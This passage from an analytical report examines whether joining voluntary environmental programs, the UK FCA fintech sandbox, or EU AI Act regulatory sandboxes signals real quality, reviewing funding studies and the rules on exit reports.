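The program may therefore have had a real effect on the largest polluters, but a large effect on all participants is hard to believe. On average, participating companies released more of the 17 chemicals per dollar of sales than other companies. So even if Khanna and Damon are right about the effect of joining, a customer might have found cleaner suppliers outside the program.

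### Early and late joiners

The list of participants can also become less informative as a program ages. The US Department of Energy and the electric utilities set up the Climate Challenge in the mid-1990s, when the utilities hoped to avoid regulation of greenhouse gases. Each participating utility chose its own commitment for 2000 and reported its progress every year. The department reviewed the reports but had no penalty for missing a target, and utilities could quit at any time.

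*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) followed 132 large investor-owned utilities. Sixty-two joined a voluntary environmental program at an official ceremony attended by Vice President Al Gore in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never did. The study first estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then compared their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

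Participants as a whole did not reduce their emissions significantly more than nonparticipants. Early joiners did, while late joiners were no different from utilities that stayed out. Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the relative reduction at 14.1% for early joiners and 1.6% for all participants. However, they illustrate the early joiners' result with a utility that goes from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, a fall of about 70%, which is inconsistent with the 14.1% estimate. The difference between early and late joiners is therefore better supported than its exact size.

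The two groups differed before the program started. Early joiners had invested more in air pollution controls than the other utilities, and they faced more pressure from politicians and regulators. Late joiners had invested less than even the utilities that never joined. By the time they signed up, other companies had earned the program a good reputation, and staying out had become awkward. Nine months after the ceremony, the nonprofit Council on Economic Priorities put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters, partly because the company had not joined. Virginia Power could have removed that complaint by signing an agreement, without cutting any emissions.

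Edelman found a similar drift at TRUSTe by checking old membership lists against sites' recent behavior. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 2006 figure is lower than the 5.4% in the main comparison, apparently because it covers all members rather than just those among the most popular sites.) Because Edelman applied the same recent ratings to every year, the rise reflects changes in who belonged to TRUSTe rather than changes in members' behavior. Respectable companies founded the program, partly to head off regulation. Sites with more controversial practices joined later and could benefit from the founders' reputation.

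### Entry rules, monitoring and expulsion

None of the five programs regularly expelled members that performed badly, but they differed in how hard they were to join and in who checked the members.

| Program | Entry | Checks on members | Members compared with others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | Mostly self-assessment, plus a fee | Mostly users' complaints | More often untrustworthy |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | Detailed evaluation and a good complaint record | Dispute resolution process | No significant difference |
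| Responsible Care | Membership in the trade association | Annual self-assessment | Dirtier at the start, no faster to improve |
| 33/50 | A commitment to take part | Emissions reports required of all plants | Disputed, with the best evidence for major polluters |
| Climate Challenge | An agreement with self-chosen goals | Self-reported data, reviewed by the department | Better only among early joiners |

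Strict entry rules limit a program's size. BBBOnLine's privacy seal had a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates and eventually closed to new applicants. Its general reliability seal had about 50,000 members, who faced less scrutiny, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy seal's members. A government that wants every important firm in its program will find it difficult to keep entry standards high.

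A rule that allows expulsion doesn't achieve much if nobody expects the organizers to use it. The chemical association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored Responsible Care, yet by the time of King and Lenox's study it had never done so. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". TRUSTe revoked two certifications in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onward required a member to change anything. Members paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, which gave it a financial reason not to investigate them closely.

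King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US nuclear industry set up to police itself. The institute twice passed its own assessments to the federal nuclear regulator, and in one case the regulator then ordered a shutdown. Other researchers credit the institute with making accidents less likely. It had advantages that would be hard to copy, since it dealt with fewer companies and they faced little competition. But its members also knew that a bad private assessment could reach a regulator who could close a plant. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier or the press.

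Outside pressure may also explain why the early joiners in the Climate Challenge improved even though the program itself had no sanctions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho found that these utilities operated in states whose members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws, and that they spent more on dealing with regulators. Politicians and regulators were already watching them much more closely than the late joiners, who signed the same kind of agreement.

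Publishing results seems to help less than one might expect. Anyone could look up a Responsible Care member's emissions in the EPA's register, yet members did not improve faster than other firms. The raw numbers were probably too hard to use. King and Lenox had to weight the chemicals, match thousands of plants to employment records and adjust for the type of product to identify which firms were unusually dirty. A journalist or a customer would have needed someone to publish that comparison.

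Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and found participants' performance disappointing, according to Environmental Protection's *Study: Voluntary Programs Fall Short of Expectations* (2008). Darnall suggested that some participants took the credit without following the program's goals. Others may have met those goals while companies outside the program set themselves harder goals.

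The most recent meta-analysis, *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024), pooled 103 studies of 23 programs and found that results depended on how rigorously each program was run. Better-governed programs improved participants' environmental and financial performance. This helps explain why studies of single programs contradict one another, although it cannot settle the dispute over 33/50, where researchers disagree about the same program. The evidence that better governance caused these improvements is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because there were only 23 programs and sponsors may find it easier to impose strict rules where regulators are already threatening to act or where firms were willing to improve anyway.

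Outsiders would need to know a program's rules to use this finding. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs* compares more than 400 programs around the world and finds that their rules differ widely. Weak monitoring lets members avoid their obligations even where the standards are strong, and programs with weak standards can misleadingly claim to improve their members as much as other programs do.

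## The UK fintech sandbox: what entry did to funding

Researchers could measure how chemical plants and websites behaved, but they knew much less about how investors and customers responded when a firm joined a program. For UK financial technology start-ups ("fintechs"), by contrast, commercial databases record when firms raise money and from whom, but outsiders normally can't see how their supervised trials went. The FCA, which runs AI Live Testing, has also run a sandbox for fintechs since 2016, and two teams of economists have studied whether getting into it brought them more investment.

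### How a firm gets in and what happens there

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* lists five criteria that an applicant must meet. The product must fall within the FCA's remit, be genuinely new and benefit consumers, and the firm must be ready for a live trial and need the sandbox's help. Some of this bears on safety, because the FCA wants to see safeguards for customers and a way to compensate them if something goes wrong. But the FCA also counts it against a firm if it already has significant resources for regulatory compliance, or if its business model fits easily into the existing rules. A cautious firm with a conventional payment service would probably not get in, and its rejection would not be evidence against the service.

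*Regulator Reputation and Stakeholder Participation* (Fahy, 2022) points out that regulators often struggle to get high-technology firms to take part in their work. The FCA's sandbox, by contrast, receives many more applications than it accepts. In the first five rounds it accepted 131 of 375 applications, or 35%, according to figures the FCA (2026) released after a freedom of information request. In 2025 the acceptance rate was 13%, according to the FCA's *Innovation Insights*. Common reasons for rejection were that a product had become conventional, its benefit to consumers was unclear or the firm had no suitable testing plan.

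The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the sandbox process. A panel of senior officials decides on each application that passes an initial check. The FCA then assigns the firm a case officer, who helps it prepare the trial. A firm that needs legal authorization gets a restricted version, which may limit the number or type of customers it can serve. The trial normally lasts about six months, after which the firm leaves the sandbox and has three months to send the FCA a final report on the results. If the trial succeeded, the firm can apply to have any restrictions lifted.

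The FCA publishes the names of the firms it accepts, but it promises not to share a firm's information with outsiders unless the firm consents or the law requires it. Investors therefore generally have to ask the firm how its trial went. The FCA also tells applicants to avoid "seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement", presumably because some apply mainly to be associated with it.

### Funding before and after entry

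In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the first five groups of entrants, which the FCA announced between November 2016 and April 2019. They counted 118 firms and found 106 of them in PitchBook, a database of investment deals, which they used to track the firms' funding from 2014 to mid-2019. After excluding firms with missing information and those belonging to large or listed companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, they had 56 firms in the main sample.

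Investors may like the same firms as the FCA, so Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that had already entered the sandbox with firms that would enter later. Because every firm got in eventually, the FCA's preferences can't explain the difference unless they changed from one round to the next. The method also works only if early and late entrants would have raised money at a similar pace without the sandbox. The researchers found no sign that firms had begun to raise more than later entrants in the year before they entered, and few systematic differences between the groups in age, location or leadership. With only 56 firms, though, these checks can easily miss a moderate difference.

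A second comparison used 54 of the sandbox firms and 158 fintechs that never entered, matched on age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's gender.

Both comparisons led to nearly the same result. Cornelli and colleagues report that entrants raised about 15% more capital, or $700,000. The chance that a firm raised any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points in the first comparison and 3.3 in the second, about half the average of 6.1%. If that increase lasted for two years, it would amount to roughly one additional quarter with funding for every four firms.

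When the researchers compared how much the same investor put into different firms in the same quarter, firms that had entered the sandbox received more. General enthusiasm for fintech therefore doesn't seem to explain the extra funding. A tax break that gave investors more money to spend, for example, would not explain why they put more of it into sandbox firms.

### What 15% more capital means

The 15% is hard to interpret. Economists often study amounts of money as logarithms, because small differences between logarithms are close to percentage differences. But zero has no logarithm, and the 56 firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, so Cornelli and colleagues added 1 to every amount first. This solution is common, but it makes the result depend on the unit of money.

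Suppose a firm raises $1 million in a quarter instead of nothing. Then log(1 + amount) goes up by 13.8 if the researcher counts in dollars, by 0.69 in millions, and by 0.01 in hundreds of millions. None of these is a percentage increase, because no percentage takes a firm from zero to $1 million.

Cornelli and colleagues appear to have measured funding in hundreds of millions of dollars before taking logarithms. The largest amount in their data is $387 million and the largest logarithm is 1.583, which is log(1 + 3.87). The average logarithm over all quarters is 0.029, so their estimated increase of 0.148 is about five times the average. For a firm that would otherwise have raised nothing, that increase would mean about $16 million in a single quarter, which is hard to believe. The $700,000 figure is 15% of $4.7 million. They call the $4.7 million the average deal, but it is the average over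 all quarters, including those without a deal.

The estimate may also describe an unusual firm. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and its chief executive's gender. Unless researchers first center these variables on their averages, the main estimate applies to a firm with a value of zero on all three, which here is a brand-new firm outside London whose chief executive isn't a man. The paper doesn't mention centering. About four-fifths of the chief executives in the sample were men, half the firms were in London and the median firm was four years old in 2019.

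When the researchers matched sandbox firms with outsiders in two other ways, the estimates stayed positive but fell to between 0.027 and 0.064, less than half of the main estimate. The direction of the effect is therefore much better supported than its size.

The 3.1-point increase in the chance of raising money is the more useful result, because it doesn't depend on the unit. However, it comes from regressions with the same interactions and rests on few events, since firms raised money in only about 55 of the sample's 908 quarterly observations.

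### Publicity, a stamp of approval or cheaper compliance

Cornelli and colleagues consider three explanations for the additional funding. The announcement could work as marketing, attracting attention and money whatever the firm's quality. Investors could treat the FCA's choice as evidence that the firm is good. Or the sandbox could make the firm a better investment by lowering the cost and uncertainty of complying with regulation.

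These explanations have different implications for whether sandbox entry is a reputational signal detached from a firm's quality. If firms raise more money only because entry brings publicity, the signal is detached. If investors treat entry as a stamp of approval, their inference may or may not be sound, depending on how well the FCA chooses firms and what investors think it is choosing for. If the case officer's help has made a firm more likely to succeed, investors are responding to a real improvement.

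The researchers favor the second and third explanations. Their main evidence for a stamp of approval is that entry helped most where investors knew least. The estimated effect was 0.106 for firms less than five years old and 0.034 for older ones. Firms that belonged to large listed companies did not raise more after entry, although two of them had raised large amounts shortly before and may have distorted that result. The number of first-time investors in a firm rose by about 30%, and the share of American investors rose by 20 percentage points. (The share of all foreign investors also rose, but not by a statistically significant amount.)

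Cornelli and colleagues argue that publicity should have helped all firms alike, so these differences count against the marketing explanation. This is the weakest step in the paper, because publicity does most for firms that nobody has heard of, and an investor in California has more to learn from a list of promising British start-ups than one in London who already knows them. The researchers concede in a footnote that marketing could help smaller and younger firms more by making investors aware of them, but they keep the two effects apart "for expositional clarity". Their evidence suggests that investors learned something new from a firm's entry, but this could have been either that the firm was good or just that it existed.

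The study tested the third explanation by looking at firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance and so presumably needed less advice from a case officer. These firms gained only about half as much from entry as others did. But the difference is significant only at the 10% level, and investors may already have trusted these executives more, in which case a stamp of approval would also have helped their firms less.

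A better reason to take the third explanation seriously is that the sandbox may have helped firms get authorized sooner. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the FCA had heard that investors can be reluctant to work with fintechs that aren't yet authorized, and it presented the sandbox as a quicker route to authorization. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of its support for innovative firms, found that insurance intermediaries in the sandbox got a decision in about 60% of the usual time. The samples were small, and the figure leaves out the weeks of help that firms received before they applied. Still, by April 2019 the sandbox had led to 41 restricted authorizations or changes to a firm's permissions. An investor who pays more for a company because it can now legally trade is responding to the authorization rather than to the reputation gained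 from taking part.

More troublingly, Cornelli and colleagues suggest that investors may see selection as a guarantee from the regulator that a firm is "viable and innovative". The FCA looks for innovation, but says in its evaluation that it doesn't focus on whether a firm's model is commercially viable or likely to be a profitable investment. Investors can therefore infer from the FCA's decision that a product is new and ready for a live trial, but not that the FCA expects the business to succeed.

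According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, firms told the FCA that taking part gave investors "a degree of reassurance", partly because the FCA oversees the tests. The sandbox does provide that oversight, but only during the trial. Disclaimers may correct some misunderstandings. When FinregE, a compliance software company, announced its place in one of the FCA's newer sandboxes for AI, it noted that taking part does not imply endorsement.

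### Money that arrived before the final report

Cornelli and colleagues found that funding rose in the first quarter after firms entered the sandbox, peaked in the third and faded after about two years. If investors had been waiting for the trial results, funding should have risen after firms finished their trials. Leaving out the first two quarters after entry reduced the estimated effect from 0.148 to 0.136, while leaving out the first four reduced it to 0.043, which was no longer significant.

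A firm that started its trial soon after the FCA announced its acceptance would have finished in the third quarter at the earliest, and might have sent its final report in the fourth. Many firms took longer. In April 2019, when the FCA had just announced the fifth group, 47 firms had completed their trials and 63 were still testing or preparing to. At most 29 of those 63 were in the fifth group, so the FCA had accepted at least 34 of them nine months or more earlier.

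Most of the measured increase therefore probably came before most of the final reports. The exact share can't be calculated without the date of each report. The increase in the first two quarters is the clearest case, since hardly any firm could have finished by then.

Cornelli and colleagues argue that the early increase supports the stamp-of-approval explanation, because funding would have grown gradually if investors had gradually found out which firms were good. But a burst of publicity or a restricted authorization granted a few weeks after entry would also have brought in money quickly. The FCA requires firms to be ready for a live trial, and a firm about to launch a product usually needs money, so some firms may have applied to the sandbox and approached investors as part of the same plan. The researchers also note that firms could tell investors about their acceptance months before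 the official announcement.

Early funding doesn't prove that investors ignored the trial results either. A firm can show its first weeks of customer data to an investor who signs a confidentiality agreement, long before it writes anything for the FCA. Venture capital investors also often pay in stages and can withhold the next payment if a trial goes badly.

The small effect after the first year is ambiguous for a similar reason. Investors may have lost interest in the sandbox, or they may have given more to firms with good results and less to firms with bad ones, so that the average hardly moved. The estimates for later quarters also depend on few firms, because the data end in mid-2019 and only the first group has data for more than eight quarters after entry.

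### The same firms compared with other start-ups

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and came to a different conclusion. They paired each of 38 sandbox firms with a start-up that had not entered the sandbox but was in the same industry and founded in the same year. They tested whether sandbox firms did better overall than their counterparts and, separately, whether sandbox firms did better after entry than before.

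The first difference could be a selection effect, because better firms may apply and the FCA may choose the better applicants. The second is closer to a treatment effect. Hellmann and colleagues prefer to call these effects "screening" and "momentum" because nobody assigned firms to the sandbox at random.

Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, compared with 12.8% for the matched firms. But sandbox firms raised money more often before entry (19.6% of quarters) than afterwards (16.2%). After adjusting for industry and date, Hellmann and colleagues found that sandbox firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely than the matched firms to raise money in a quarter, and that entry made no significant difference. Sandbox firms also had more employees than the matched firms, with no clear change after entry.

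On this evidence, investors favored these firms before the FCA admitted them to the sandbox. If so, the firms raised the additional money because of whatever had already made them attractive, and a start-up that copied only their sandbox membership would raise little extra money.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
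|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the main funding sample | 56 | 38 |
| Firms that never entered | 158 matched fintechs, in a second comparison | 38 matched high-growth start-ups |
| Share of quarters with funding | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| Change in the chance of funding after entry | Up 3.1 points | Down 1.4 points, not significant |
| Effect of entry can vary with age, location and gender | Yes | No |

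Hellmann and colleagues suspect that the difference in the last row explains why the two estimates disagree. They adjusted for firms' age and location but didn't let the effect of entry vary with either, so their estimate describes the average sandbox firm. If the 2020 estimate describes a brand-new firm outside London, both estimates could be right, because entry may help such a firm a great deal and the average firm hardly at all. The finding that younger firms gained more is consistent with this explanation.

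The comparison firms differ too. Hellmann and colleagues took theirs from Beauhurst, a database of high-growth companies that firms can enter by receiving an equity investment, among other ways. That sets a high standard for the sandbox firms on raising money. Cornelli and colleagues also compared each firm with itself over time, which removes permanent differences between firms. Hellmann and colleagues removed only differences between industries and quarters in their main analysis, although they found no significant effect on funding among sandbox firms alone either.

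The studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues did not detect an effect of entry, but their sample was too small to rule out the 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. The margin of error in Hellmann and colleagues' 2022 estimate runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 6. Their evidence for selection is also weak. Once they allowed for a change after entry, the remaining gap between sandbox firms and the others was about as large as before but no longer statistically significant.

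Hellmann and colleagues are more confident about a benefit to the rest of the industry. Two quarters after a firm entered the sandbox, more new start-ups appeared in its industry, and after four quarters, more of the industry's firms outside the sandbox raised money. They suggest that other firms can copy a solution once the FCA has accepted it from one firm. They checked several time lags and only a few showed an effect, so the result needs confirmation. If it holds, comparisons with outsiders in the same industry understate the sandbox's effect, because the outsiders gained from it too.

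Goo and Heo (2020) compared nine countries and found that introducing a sandbox increased venture investment in fintech. But governments may be more likely to open a sandbox when their fintech industry is already growing. Even if the sandboxes did cause the increase, a national total doesn't show whether investors favored the firms admitted to them.

### Survival, patents and the missing comparison

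*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the 2020 paper, repeated the funding results. It also reported that entry had a significant positive effect on firms' survival and patenting. Those two effects make it less likely that investors wasted their money, but they don't show that the products were safe for customers. A firm with more money will survive longer and can pay more patent lawyers, and a lender can stay in business for years while treating its borrowers badly.

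The FCA knows which firms it rejected, so its evaluation could compare them with the firms that took part, which few outsiders could do. About two years after the first trials, 76% of the firms that had tested in the first group were still active in the UK, compared with 57% of those rejected. With 24 firms accepted and 45 rejected, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The FCA had also chosen firms that were more ready to launch, so some difference was likely even if the sandbox did not help them.

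The evaluation also reports that 17 of the 44 start-ups in the first three groups found a buyer or an investor "during or after their test". The FCA did not separate the two periods, so readers can't tell how many investors committed before the test ended.

Neither team of economists compared firms whose trials went well with firms whose trials went badly, so their averages can't show whether the funding gain depended on the trial results.

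The FCA could make the comparison, since it receives the final reports and can look up later funding, but it would first have to decide what counts as a bad result. About 90% of the firms that completed their trials carried on with the product immediately afterwards, so only about five of the first 47 did not. Carrying on is also a weak measure of a trial's result, because a firm can continue after a poor trial or drop a product that worked because too few people wanted it. A more useful grade would record whether the product did what the firm promised and whether customers lost money or misunderstood what they were buying. The FCA had accepted 172 applications by the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*, which might be enough to detect a large difference in later funding between good and bad trials but not a small one.

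To test whether entry itself affects funding, the FCA could compare firms that were narrowly accepted with firms that were narrowly rejected. The two groups would have been nearly alike when they applied, so any later gap in funding would be easier to attribute to entry. With a current acceptance rate of 13%, there should be plenty of narrowly rejected firms to study.

### The charge of riskwashing

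Brown and Piroska (2022), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, object to the sandbox on broader grounds, arguing that its design advances the "riskwashing" of fintech while appearing to control risk. Unlike safety-washing, which firms do, their charge concerns the regulator, whose own program they say helps risky products gain acceptance.

*Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance* argues that fintech speeds up a shift from bank-based to market-based finance, and that it could disrupt society by sorting people according to their data. Dangers like these would not show up in a six-month trial with a limited number of customers. Such a trial can test whether customers of a new lending app understand its fees, but not what happens when most lenders score people in the same way. The paper recommends more "veto players and veto points", meaning more bodies with the power to stop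 a product and more occasions to do so.

The funding studies support part of this criticism. At least one found that the sandbox helps firms grow, and the FCA was open about wanting to attract investment. But the sandbox could help a firm raise money without disguising its risks. To show that riskwashing takes place, researchers would need evidence that investors or customers underestimate a product's risks because it went through the sandbox, or that sandbox products harm people more often than their reputation suggests. Brown and Piroska base their case on the sandbox's design and the ideas about innovation behind it, which can show how riskwashing might happen but not how often it does.

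The FCA's evaluation appeared before their article, but it contains most of what the regulator could say in reply. Sandbox firms must meet the same basic conditions for authorization as any other applicant, and the FCA agrees specific protections with each of them. Laka, for example, wanted to sell bicycle insurance that charged customers at the end of each month based on that month's claims. Nobody could know the price in advance, so Laka set a maximum premium, which it might not have done without supervision.

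The FCA hoped that its support would encourage firms to treat customers fairly and be open with the regulator, but said it did not have "sufficient evidence to claim that this is occurring". It had reviewed two firms that received help from its separate unit for automated financial advice. The findings were mostly positive, though the firms needed to improve how they applied the rules on disclosing costs.

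Funding is easier to count, and supporters now feature it prominently when they present the sandbox. *Innovation Insights* says that Amplifi, a firm that uses AI to make financial and legal disclosures clearer, raised about £2.7 million after working with the FCA. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, which quotes the FCA's head of innovation, cites the 50% and 15% figures as signs of "a structural advantage that the UK deliberately created". It does not mention that Hellmann and colleagues found no such increase after entry.

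## AI regulatory sandboxes and the documents firms leave with

A firm that finishes a trial in the FCA's fintech sandbox writes the final report itself, and outsiders normally don't see it. In the AI sandboxes the European Union is setting up, the authority writes a report on the trial and gives it to the firm. Customers could then judge the firm by official findings instead of its participation alone, if the report contains findings and they get to see it.

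### The written proof and the exit report

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, including hiring software. Under Article 57, a firm that has taken part in a regulatory sandbox can ask the authority for written proof of the activities "successfully carried out" in it. The authority also provides an exit report on the activities, results and lessons learned.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, sets minimum contents for the written proof and the exit report. The written proof lists the kinds of development and testing the firm carried out successfully, the legal requirements the authority evaluated, and whether the firm completed the project. The exit report adds the main regulatory problems and their solutions, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The final rules may differ, partly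 because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets them cover more subjects.

The draft doesn't require the authority to score the system or judge whether it met the requirements. Article 57 does require results, so a thorough authority might report error rates for different groups of people, but a less thorough one could write several pages on how the law applies to a product and hardly mention how well the product worked.

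A firm can use both documents to help show that it complies with the Act, either in a conformity assessment (the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements) or when regulators inspect products already on sale. Assessors and regulators must take the documents "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". This probably means that assessors should give credit for work the sandbox authority has already done, although read literally it would make even a critical exit report count in a firm's favor.

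According to the draft, neither document has the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the formal statement that a system meets the Act's requirements. Finishing a sandbox doesn't create a presumption that the system complies, and it isn't official approval to sell the system.

### Who can publish the findings

Article 57 lets either the firm or the authority block publication of the exit report, and even the European Commission needs the firm's agreement to read it.

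The draft rules protect firms less. They would let the authority publish "relevant key findings" from the exit report if these contain nothing confidential, and they don't mention needing the firm's agreement. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, suggested clarifying whether this power applies only when a firm has refused to publish the full report. If authorities can publish findings after a refusal, a firm with a bad report could not count on keeping all of it private.

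Under the draft, information is also presumed to be disclosable unless the sandbox plan marks it as confidential. The firm and the authority agree on the plan at the start, so the firm would have to say what is confidential before it knows the test results, which would make it harder to hide only the bad ones. But a cautious firm could try to mark nearly everything as confidential, and the two sides can change the plan later.

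Authorities must also publish annual reports, or abstracts of them, covering incidents and lessons from their sandboxes. Article 57 doesn't require authorities to name the firms involved.

### Protection from fines

A firm that keeps to its plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined by the authorities for breaking the AI Act. The same protection covers other laws if the authorities responsible for them actively helped supervise the trial and gave guidance. The firm remains liable for any damage the trial causes to other people.

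This protection has limited value because the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a product goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A firm that tests its software only in its own offices therefore has little need of the protection, but one that tries it on real job applicants may need it badly.

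Protection from fines is most valuable to firms that fear they will break the rules, so a program that offers it could attract riskier products than one that doesn't. But some of those firms may just be unsure what a new law requires, and helping them is one of the sandboxes' official purposes.

### One firm from application to exit

Suppose a start-up has developed software that ranks job applicants and hopes to sell it to a supermarket chain. The start-up applies to a sandbox that follows the Commission's draft. It can truthfully tell the chain that it has applied, but this means little because any developer can apply.

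The authority has three months to decide. It considers whether the start-up needs the sandbox, what regulators could learn from the project, whether the project serves the public interest, and how innovative, mature and economically viable the proposal is. If the start-up gets in, it can say that a public authority selected its project on these grounds, but not that the authority found the software safe or fair. Safety is not one of the listed criteria, and the authority hasn't supervised any tests yet.

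The start-up might also mention its selection to investors. The FCA says it doesn't focus on whether a fintech is commercially viable, but under the Commission's draft, authorities would consider this. The EDPS warned that authorities may find viability "complex or even impossible" to assess, and noted that the AI Act doesn't include it as a criterion. If the criterion stays in the final rules, start-ups could truthfully tell investors that officials had considered their projects' viability, even if the officials had no good way to judge it.

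The start-up and the authority then agree on a plan, and the chain tries the software in a few stores. During the trial, the start-up can say that an authority is supervising it and that data protection regulators are involved. It can't say that the sandbox protects anyone from claims by applicants the software harms.

The tests show that the software ranks applicants over 50 below equally qualified younger ones. The start-up narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The authority can suspend the trial if it considers the remaining gap a significant risk that the start-up can't adequately reduce. It must then inform the Commission's AI Office, but Article 57 doesn't require it to inform the public.

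If the authority lets the trial continue, the start-up completes it and receives the exit report within two months. A good report would describe the remaining gap, but the written proof might state only that the start-up successfully carried out tests for age bias. The start-up could show the chain the proof and withhold the report without saying anything false, and a busy manager could easily think the software had passed.

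Neither document would entitle the start-up to call its software certified or approved. The start-up would need a conformity assessment to claim that the software complies with the Act. If it retrained the software after the trial, the exit report would also describe an older version than the one on sale.

Neither Article 57 nor the draft sets specific rules on how firms may advertise their participation, but the AI Act leaves consumer protection law in force.

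### Spain's eleven diplomas

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026). It closed on June 12, 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, 2026) reports that the program received 44 applications and that 11 systems completed it and received diplomas. Participants first got training and advice on the law, then analyzed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance with the AI Act.

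If 12 systems entered and 11 received diplomas, a customer learns little more from a diploma than from the system's admission to the sandbox. The high completion rate could mean that the sandbox helped firms fix their products, or that the final check was lenient. The ministry's announcement contains no test results that would help a customer tell which.

The announcement also gives no figures on participants' funding or sales. The sandbox's clearest public benefit is a set of technical guides to the rules for high-risk systems, which firms that never took part can also use.

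It's unclear how many other national sandboxes are running. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reported in May that only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had described Denmark's as operational a year earlier. The two sources may define an AI sandbox differently, and more sandboxes may have opened since May. The July amendments gave member states an extra year to open theirs. Spain plans further rounds under a bill its government approved in May.

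Nobody can yet know whether the exit documents speed up compulsory conformity assessments. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. By October 2026, only one of the supporting technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality. Spain's authority therefore had to check systems against requirements whose technical details were mostly unsettled, and some of its conclusions may need revision before the rules apply.

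AI sandboxes lack results of their own, so their supporters often cite the fintech sandbox. The Future of Life Institute, for example, says firms that successfully completed testing with the FCA received 6.6 times as much fintech investment as their peers. This is far more than the disputed 15% increase that Cornelli and colleagues found, and the ratio alone can't rule out a selection effect.

New EU guidance may lead to better evidence on sandboxes. Member states agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general on December 4, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles include guidance on collecting and analyzing results. They are not binding, as Divissenko noted in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) when the Commission proposed them.

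### Sandboxes with other purposes

A customer outside the EU may learn even less from the word "sandbox". *Global AI Sandboxes*, an overview from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, includes both regulatory sandboxes and "innovation sandboxes", which help organizations experiment with AI and adopt it. A company that had only received help using AI could truthfully say it had been in a government AI sandbox. According to the overview, the Trump administration supports AI sandboxes throughout the United States. The 2025 edition listed Delaware's as approved and Oklahoma's as proposed.

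Some sandboxes exist partly because regulators don't yet know how to judge a product. In November 2026 the UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced one for AI in mental health. It will explore how safety approaches in such products can be "effectively evaluated and regulated" (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). Firms that join may help the regulator develop a good test, but joining can't show that their own products would pass it.

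Sandboxes also differ in the relief they offer. The principles that EU member states agreed on in December allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, whereas Article 57 protects firms from fines. An exemption makes participation harder to interpret, because a product that worked well under relaxed rules may not meet the normal ones.

### Whether the documents tie reputation to findings

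Customers can know that an exit report exists, which is an advantage over most private test results. A customer who knows that a firm completed an EU sandbox also knows that the authority should have written a report, so the firm's silence about it is informative.

The supermarket chain could therefore ask for the complete exit report before signing a contract. Article 57 doesn't expressly forbid a firm from showing the report to a customer in confidence. If the start-up offered only the written proof, the chain would have good reason to suspect the report was unfavorable. The start-up's reputation with that customer would therefore depend at least partly on the findings.

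Smaller customers may not know that there are two documents, or may lack the bargaining power to insist on seeing both. The draft also lets a participant ask to end its own trial early. It counts the deadline for the exit report from the completion of participation, so it's unclear whether a firm that withdraws would receive one.

A full report can still mislead if the authority was lenient. Marcelin warns that some countries may have fewer resources for their sandboxes and that developers might choose the less strict ones. Two exit reports could then look alike even though one authority had tested the product much more rigorously than the other. Article 57 also tells authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", and officials who have spent months helping a firm may be reluctant to write that it failed. An exit report on one product would also do little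 to answer a broader criticism, reported in The Regulatory Review, that sandboxes put up a "façade of regulatory legitimacy" while doing too little about systemic risk.

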